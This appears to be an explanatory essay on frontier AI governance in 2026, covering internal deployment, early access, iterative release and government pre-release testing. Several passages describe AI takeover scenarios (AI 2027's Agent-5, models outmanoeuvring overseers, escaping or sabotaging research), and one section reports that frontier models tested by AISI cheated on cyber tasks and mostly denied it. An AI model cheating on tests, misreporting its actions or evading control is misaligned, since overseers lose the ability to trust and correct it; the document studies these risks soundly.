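# Disclosure and early access as substitutes for public AI release

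## From training to release: who can use a new model and who knows about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their staff can use a new model before anyone else. Most models are then sold to the public, but some never are, and in 2026 some of the strongest have stayed inside the companies that built them. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have looked for ways to warn the world about a powerful model without releasing it. These include testing by government institutes, early access for selected companies, reports to regulators, and published accounts of what the model can do. How well these measures can substitute for public release depends partly on what happens to a model between its training and its release.

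### The stages of access

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. During training, only the people building the model can use it, and even they have gaps in their knowledge of it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it.

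The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees use the model in their work, and knowledge of its abilities spreads through the company and, as rumour, some way beyond it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any model doing "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, even if customers can use it too. Regulators have good reason to adopt this wider definition, because it still covers a model that continues the same sensitive work after its release. The narrower definition is more useful for studying how far insiders are ahead of everyone else.

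A company can deploy a model internally before it finishes training it. Anthropic's staff made wide use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, while the company was still developing it. Meanwhile, the company's own teams test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They may also bring in a nonprofit evaluator such as METR or a safety institute, meaning a government body that tests frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside testers can learn a great deal about the model, but they have access to examine it, not to use it for their own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a closer arrangement that the company has begun to try, in which outsiders called "embedded evaluators" have access much like an employee's.

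A few outsiders may then get the model for real work. This stage is short before an ordinary commercial launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who try a new model on their own workloads days before its general release. But a model can stop at this stage. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as models that companies gave to selected organisations under "trusted-access" programmes in early 2026.

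After public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. The company usually publishes a system card at the same time, giving its own account of the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Customers do not always get the same version as staff. Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions. The public version may also be a smaller model. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it for themselves, and sell cheaper models "distilled" from it, meaning trained on its outputs.

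The last stage is the release of downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without going through a company. Companies rarely publish the weights of their best commercial models, so a similar level of ability usually reaches this stage through another developer's open-weight model. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and GovAI records that Anthropic withdrew both Mythos and Fable, its widely available model, in 2026 because of US export controls.

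### Information without use

Before a model's public release, outsiders can learn about it through disclosure, and a chosen few can use it through early access.

A regulator normally gets disclosure. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every quarter, but the officials who read it don't need to have used the models. A testing body gets some access to the model and draws its own conclusions. Selected firms can also use the model and make discoveries on their own systems, though they may not be told how the developer uses it internally. The public gets at most a document. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, including a marked increase in hacking ability, when very few readers could use the model to check them.

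Outsiders can learn things from disclosure that they couldn't learn from using a model. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about their internal models, and the answers to several of them are in the company's records: what share of its internal computing goes to models used for privileged work, whether those models run without human steering for minutes or for days, and what proportion of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues would publish the answers only as summaries and give the sensitive detail in confidence to regulators and trusted third parties, since full publication could expose a company's research strategy or push its rivals to automate faster.

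### Why a gap opens

The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or in ability, between the best model in use inside the companies and the best one the public can use. Part of the gap is the time that testing takes, which few people object to. Another part is the work of turning a model into a product. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists this work: filters against misuse, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud providers, legal and communications work, and extra training in skills such as slide design that a company's own researchers do not need. Running a very large model for millions of customers may also cost more than it earns.

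Secrecy is a stronger motive, and probably a growing one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a company has little reason to sell its competitors a tool that speeds up research. Once a model is on sale, rivals can also distil it. Stix and colleagues add that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so the first company to automate it may be able to keep extending its lead.

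Caution about misuse and loss of control has recently become a public reason for withholding models as well. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely, and that some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

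Some models were never products. Google trained a coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", on its proprietary data for its own engineers to use. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

It is hard to tell these motives apart from outside, because a company that withholds a model out of caution also withholds it from competitors. Revenue, leaks, and what the interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called a culture of boasting all work against withholding. Still, of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and the answers are forecasts, but they come from people who work in the field.

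### What companies do with a model in the meantime

AI companies use a new model mainly to build the next one. Charnock and colleagues list the privileged tasks as AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that all this runs on. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Output per worker does not translate directly into progress, though, and METR's figure for the pace of improvement is lower. With help from AI, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

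Internal use of a model also affects people who will never use it themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public deployment, because a company's decisions about what its best model may work on determine which products exist later and how soon. When a public product is faulty, customers can complain and companies often respond, but nobody outside the company is in a position to complain about a faulty model used only for internal research.

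Anthropic has now put a small limit on this use. It promises that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise to deride it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei's own proposal for legislation was 60 to 90 days. As worded, the promise does not stop the company from using the model for other work during those two weeks, or require anyone to tell the public that the model exists.

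### How wide the gap is

No company regularly publishes how long it uses models internally before announcing or releasing them, so estimates come from single cases and informed guesses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the usual period at "weeks or months". It reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Buck gives one month for the same model, though the two may be counting from different starting points. Both periods end at the announcement, when most people still could not use the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as other models that were apparently used internally before release, but does not give durations.

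Earlier gaps were sometimes longer. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. It said it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement. Its first "reasoning" model, o1, stayed secret for about ten months. Buck thinks competition has since shortened these delays, and estimates that everything an insider knows, including safety methods and training techniques, is now worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. This is one well-connected outsider's guess, but the company staff Buck asked gave similar answers.

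Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which can be downloaded, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber abilities. Both figures compare open-weight models with the best closed models that Epoch can measure, so they leave out the time when an ability is used only inside a company. The full delay between an ability's first use there and its availability to everybody includes that period too.

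The ability gap between a company's newest model and what the public can use is roughly the release delay multiplied by the rate at which models are improving. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index of general ability, so the frontier was moving at about 2 points a month. At that rate, a company that holds a model for two months is 4 points ahead of the public. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay puts it 8 points ahead, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This is only an illustration, but a doubling is close to what METR found at Anthropic, and in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

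Sources disagree about how large the ability gap is today. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the proposed waiting periods. It finds that a company barred from using its newest model for research would lose little time, because the previous model is "only slightly behind". Mills's anonymous sources call the unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale. Their description is weak evidence of a large gap, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence, at least in mathematics. Both accounts could be right if successive models differ only a little and the public is several models behind.

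The delay may also grow. Patel expects it to, because releasing a model slows down a company that is racing to automate its own research. Buck expected competition to shorten the delay in the near term, but thought this would reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead. While Anthropic's pause lasts, its public models don't improve, so every improvement inside the company widens the gap. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which narrows the gap.

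### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a company can put outsiders at risk merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in private. A thief may steal the weights, or employees may misuse the model in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's machines, and it could do this during training, before any pre-release test. The paper rejects the analogy with cars, which manufacturers crash-test before sale because the danger begins with driving. Testing AI models before release rests on roughly the same assumption, that a model can harm only its customers and their victims. If that were true, a long gap between training and release would be only a nuisance.

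A company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off sale, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is running the model. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and publish rules for how they would disclose what they found. It still considered testing before release necessary, but not sufficient. It also granted that secrecy slightly reduces the risk of theft, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of.

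This was largely a forecast when METR wrote it. By November 2026, Mills could attribute some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model guards against misuse by customers, which may be reason enough to do it, but it doesn't reduce the dangers METR listed.

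Withholding a model also has disadvantages, as METR's own example shows. People are easy to fool with fake pictures if they don't know that software can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. Once they know, they can learn to distrust pictures. Public release spreads this knowledge without anyone planning it. It also gives people practice with a new ability, reveals faults, prompts stronger defences, distributes the power the model provides and lets outsiders check the developer's claims. Which of these benefits can society get while the model stays inside the company?

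## The view that society prepares by using new models

People who favour early public release argue that a society learns to handle a technology mainly by using it. They say nobody can predict what millions of people will do with a new model, or which of the expected harms will occur, so a developer should release each model while the stakes are fairly low, see what goes wrong, and fix it before releasing the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, makes roughly this case. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than people, and it wanted the world to encounter a series of weaker systems first, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". On this view, if companies withhold their models, people will still have to adjust eventually, but to something stronger and with less practice.

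OpenAI calls this policy "iterative deployment". Its history begins with a model that the company held back.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. Instead it published a technical paper and a much smaller version. It admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision and that other researchers could probably reproduce the model. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academics thought the fears were overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

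In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, and watch what people did with each before publishing the next. Meanwhile it shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. The full model came out in November, nine months after the announcement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the delay as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a staged release that was cut short when someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, 12 days after the company first offered it only on its own servers.

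Researchers did learn some things in the nine months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, but its own research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. More than five groups told the company they had replicated the model. OpenAI saw no significant misuse, which gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. Both sides of the present debate can cite this episode, since members of the public were already building things with the smaller versions, while the Cornell study came from a partner with early access.

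Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main models and kept them on its own servers, where developers could use them through an API. This let it widen access gradually and cut off abusers. OpenAI (2024) reports that it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers' use of GPT-4 and an earlier model, which it could not have done if the hackers had held the weights. By 2023 the policy had two justifications. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory and that society must have time to adjust. The company believed that using its tools had helped bring people into the conversation about AI. But it did not promise to release everything. *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that the balance might shift against deployment if the models helped malicious actors too much or sped up an unsafe race.

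OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, connected the policy to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in one sudden jump, the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. If it arrives gradually, each system teaches people how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said its handling of GPT-2 reflected the sudden-jump view, which it had since given up.

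Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and later headed its policy research, objected to this history. He wrote on X that the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, exactly as iterative deployment recommends, and that none of this depended on a belief in sudden AGI. The original announcement supports him on the motive, since its reasons for withholding the model all concern misuse. His account of the method is a little generous, since in February the company had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported that it "revised its stance" in May.

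Brundage thought the revised history, in which holding back GPT-2 was a mistake, was meant to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from the next person who wants to hold back a model. Without that evidence, the company would "just keep shipping". If holding back GPT-2 was instead the first round of iterative deployment, a delay of some months for testing and consultation is a normal part of the policy. The blogger Zvi sides with Brundage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He writes that the worries about GPT-2 look silly now, but the point was to find that out while OpenAI could still withdraw the model. He supports iterative deployment only if the company also uses it to find out when to stop.

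Other critics criticized the policy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said the approach works best when a company releases models often, with small changes between them. A long period of internal use makes this harder, because the public then gets several rounds of changes at once.

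OpenAI has since used the term "iterative deployment" more loosely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies it to limited use of a model by the company's own staff, because they found failures that the company's tests had missed. This fits the first of the two justifications from 2023, since the developer learns from real use, but not the second, since nobody outside the company gets practice with the model.

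### What adaptation consists of

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define "adaptation" as whatever reduces the expected harm from an AI ability without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an ability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Withholding a model acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

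A criminal might use a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its files and sell them. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that buyers cannot trust what the thief sells (remedy). To do this for every new risk, a society has to keep repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing the risk, finding possible responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience".

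These definitions don't require a public release. Early information helps with the first step, and Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws had spread. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time. But they say the third step, carrying out a response, usually needs shared awareness across government, business, research and often the general public. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A good report to a regulator may therefore achieve very little, and the case for public release is strongest at this third step.

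### Six ways that release could help

The simplest benefit is awareness, because people who have seen a model do something don't have to rely on a report that it can. In May 2019 Adam King launched TalktoTransformer, a website where visitors could try the newly released versions of GPT-2. OpenAI had written in February that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and a few minutes on King's site would have made the reason clearer than the technical paper did.

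People learn more about a model by working with it. They find out which tasks it suits and how far they can rely on it, and they discover uses that its makers did not expect. OpenAI's 2019 list of likely applications included writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, but not programming. By July, DeepTabNine had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and programming later became one of the main uses of language models.

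Users also find faults, since many people with different purposes will try things that a small team of testers would not. In March 2022, after nearly two years of offering models through its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that real use had exposed limitations in existing tests. Better tests might have found the same things.

People can also use a model to build defences against models like it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a system similar to GPT-2, and studied how to detect the text it wrote. They kept its large versions private, so their detection work did not depend on public release. Cases like this encourage people who want to give defenders a head start.

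Release also spreads power. A company that alone has the best model gets all of its advantages in research and business, and Bernardi and colleagues list the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of openness. One modest example is a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model with public weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that people could adapt it to languages with too little written text to train a model from scratch. Downloadable weights spread power furthest because the developer cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts this as a danger too, since users can remove the safeguards.

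Finally, public release lets outsiders check what a company says about its model. Academics who thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 could not test the claim until November 2019, when the full model became available to anyone with suitable hardware. Selected auditors can do some of this checking before release, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that they may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets access. Members of the public don't need this protection after a release, because anyone else can repeat their tests.

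### ChatGPT as a test

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment on these claims. The underlying technology already existed. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. In an interview excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive recalled that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API, where developers could use it, for about ten months. He had expected one of them to build a popular chatbot, but none did. A commenter below the transcript adds that Anthropic had trained an extremely similar assistant long before and kept it for research, and that it generated almost no excitement.

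OpenAI's staff had access to ChatGPT's model and every document about it, but they did not foresee what would happen when the public could try it for free. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an account of a betting pool in which staff guessed how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million people tried it within five days.

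However, several things changed at once. Users now had a dialogue instead of an interface for programmers, and Altman thought this was what people had wanted all along. The chatbot was free, and OpenAI had trained the new model specifically for conversation. Another commenter on the interview says the company had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, so developers' earlier access may have been more limited than it sounds. The timing was also good. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had decided to shelve the chatbot, but reversed course partly because tools such as Stable Diffusion had caused a surge of activity in AI.

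We cannot separate these causes, but we may not need to here. Public release usually means a free, easy-to-use product, and a technical paper or an API account is a fair stand-in for disclosure or early access. ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that most people can remain unaware of what a model can do even after its developer has published documents about it and given selected users access.

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 is weaker evidence for releasing the newest model quickly than for public access in general. According to Sam Altman, the technology that astonished people was about ten months old, so the public learned a great deal from something well behind what a frontier company could have had by then. Someone who wants to withhold frontier models could argue that cheap, easy access to last year's model is enough. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it is today, because ten months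 of progress now makes a much larger difference.

A million sign-ups are also evidence of curiosity rather than preparation. Zvi calls the launch a "starting gun" that massively increased interest and spending on language models and brought OpenAI a lot of capital. Anyone who credits public release with alerting governments and employers also has to count its effect on investors and competitors.

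### The case against delay in 2026

*Beware delaying public deployment*, posted around June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, applies this view to today's internal models. Its author calls the argument tentative and says he could easily change his mind. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for this model on 7 April but gave access only to selected technology partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By the time of the post, Anthropic's staff had been using a first version of the model for four months.

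The author mainly worries that an AI system will seize power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. He imagines a company whose newest model can do AI research by itself. The staff have it build a more capable successor, which the company then releases to the public. If the successor is both able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise it does research inside the company, and the cycle repeats. Because the catastrophe in this story follows a public release, the obvious time for a safety check is just before a release.

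He thinks that this would be too late, because the goals of the released model depend on the goals of the model that built it. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals its developers never intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after anyone could have prevented it. He also doesn't expect a company to keep such a model from the public for long. The model might behave well in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competitors and governments in a race would want something so useful. It might also escape, or a thief might steal the weights and release them.

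If internal research is the decisive stage, outsiders need to know how good the internal models are while they can still intervene. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the acceleration, the public's models are months behind, and no effective action follows. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises part of the same concern, that if AI speeds up AI development, governments may not recognise new weapons and cyber threats in time to respond. The author adds that a public release gives more people access to the technology and gives outsiders better tools for safety research and for coordinating with each other.

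I find this step less secure than the one before it. 

This view depends on outsiders noticing what a new model can do and then acting in a way that changes what happens inside the company. An alarmed public could demand limits on internal research, but investors could also give the company more money for that research, as they did after ChatGPT's release.

The author accepts that limited access, as an alternative to full release, could give outside safety researchers, policymakers and businesses some of the benefits. But he guesses that an arrangement like Project Glasswing loses most of them, because only a full release reveals a model's true capabilities and makes society broadly aware of them. He doesn't break the loss down by type of benefit. His guess is plausible for awareness and for the sharing of power, which grow with the number of users. It is less obvious for defence or safety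 research, where a few hundred well-chosen people might do much of the useful work.

He therefore advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Withholding a model from customers while researchers continue to use and develop it widens the internal-public gap. If the company holds back both groups, the gap need not grow, and the dangerous stage comes later. If a model is nearly able to automate AI research, he would prefer that the company release it before using it for that research at all. He is also wary of some disclosure laws for this reason. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, which could delay public access.

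He concedes that delay has advantages. One is that holding back the earliest models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk of misuse in the short term. He finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because public use teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, the worst weapons may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent. The most important factor would then be how well society has handled the whole transition, and he thinks this favours release. He adds that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that models can refuse dangerous requests in biology while hampering defenders less than they would in hacking.

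A company could try to keep the public permanently behind, so that defenders always had better models. The author admits this might be the best policy against misuse for some years. He rejects it because it would be expensive and need great discipline, and because society would be unprepared for a single sudden jump in what the public can use. He thinks the benefits of release outweigh the risk of misuse, unless one looks only weeks or months ahead. He would have released Mythos soon after training because he thought it quite unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. That judgement does not apply to a later, riskier model, for which he says the trade-offs may become real.

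The second objection is that release helps rivals, which he calls plausibly the biggest downside. Other developers can distil a public model or use it to automate their own research. Powerful AI then arrives sooner, and the leading company loses some of its lead. He currently guesses that the benefits outweigh this too, partly because a company might block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. But such a block would weaken his case, because outsiders could not try the model's ability to do AI research, which is what makes internal use decisive.

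He also concedes that delaying public release could be a good first step if it led companies to delay internal use too, and he asks people who have this plan to admit it. By his argument, Anthropic's delay of one model's full internal deployment does more for safety than its pause on public releases.

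## The view that government testers should see new models first

Some people who worry about unreleased models want a government to examine them before anyone else outside the company does. Government testers can try to get a new model to do dangerous things, compare the results with what intelligence agencies know, and warn the officials responsible for responding. They can do this while criminals and foreign powers still have no access to the model. None of this requires a public release, so in principle it could continue for as long as companies keep their best models private.

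Part of the case for government testers is that they can use secret information. To judge how much a model would help someone break into a military network or a power station, a tester needs to know how well those systems are defended, and governments are unlikely to tell a company or a university. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, mentions testing in classified settings and evaluators from across government.

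This view also depends on who learns the results first. After a public release, attackers and defenders can find out what a model can do on the same day. A government tester who sees a model break common software can tell only the people who maintain it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a "clearinghouse" for roughly this purpose. Led by the Treasury, officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure are to find and confirm software flaws together and decide which to repair first.

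Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a more historical argument in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Before 1833, laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In that year Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he gave AISI, with its hundred or more technical experts, as the modern example.

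The factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, but AISI has no power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Before 1833, Britain had roughly the opposite problem, because it had factory laws but lacked experts to enforce them.

### From agreement to result

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer on who may handle the model, how to protect it from theft, and what the testers may tell others. A frontier model is extremely valuable, so a developer has good reason to worry about a careless or dishonest official. Trump's order provides for protection against such insiders, along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

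The developer then supplies a version of the model. NIST says that for tests related to national security, developers frequently give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary commercial model refuses many requests for help with hacking, and a tester who gets a refusal learns only that the safeguard worked that time. With the safeguards off, the tester can see what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do after finding a way around the refusals. To measure the danger of the product on sale, the tester also needs the version that customers will get.

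Government testers may have little time with a model. Trump's order envisages access for up to 30 days, while CAISI's announcement of its agreements doesn't specify a period. Even a prompt government test can come well after a company's own employees have started using a model, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview.

In that time, testers may measure a model's abilities, for instance by asking it to break into a practice system. AISI has also run large experiments on how conversational models persuade people. Testers may look for weaknesses or examine how a model behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes, including the American one, now use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, so testers in different countries can at least run the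 same tests.

The developer can use the results to improve the model, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give feedback on the evaluations.

Very little of what government testers learn has to reach the public. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name those models or describe what they could do. Early access may be enough for a government that wants to prepare its own networks, but an ordinary hospital or software company gets nothing from it unless an official passes on a warning.

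### Two British tests

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models with those of closed ones. It matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. Two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

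Suppose a company gives a government a new model 30 days before releasing it. If an open model with similar hacking ability follows 4 to 7 months after the release, the government has 5 to 8 months between first seeing the model and the day anyone can download something comparable. At the 2025 pace, it would have had 7 to 11 months. Open models are therefore catching up two or three months sooner, and a 30-day test before release makes up for one of those months.

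This rough calculation leaves out the time a company spends on internal use or on access for selected partners. If a company gave the government its model at the start of internal use, the warning would be longer. The calculation also covers only hacking, and other abilities may spread at different speeds.

The second test concerned honesty. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

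Test scores can mislead when a model cheats. In a typical hacking exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program marks the attempt as successful if the text is correct. A model that gets the text by a forbidden shortcut receives credit for a skill it may not have. If it then denies cheating, testers can find out only by examining what it did, step by step. A government that gets a model for a few weeks may be short of the time and skilled people needed to do this.

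A model that cheats on a test may still reveal a dangerous ability, even if the testers fail to measure the one they were looking for. If it is good at finding shortcuts through the test, it may be good at finding them elsewhere. A score alone would not show this, so a minister or agency head who sees only a summary also needs to know how the model got its score.

### The American arrangements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. They built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to suit the directives of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

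Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the intelligence agencies a large role as well. The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

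The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it. Developers and officials can then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

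The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", though many descriptions say the 30 days come before public release. A company that followed the whole procedure would give its model to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

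The threshold also depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or automate much of AI research, would be a covered frontier model only if it was also good enough at hacking. The strongest models tend to be good at many things, so the benchmark may cover most of them. But officials who test a model because of its hacking ability may not spend much of their 30 days on its ability to build its successor, which the AI Futures Project considers the decisive danger.

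Developers do not have to take part. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale advised its clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto over a launch and that developers kept control of its timing. An official who found a serious danger could warn other agencies and try to persuade the company, but could not use the order to stop the release.

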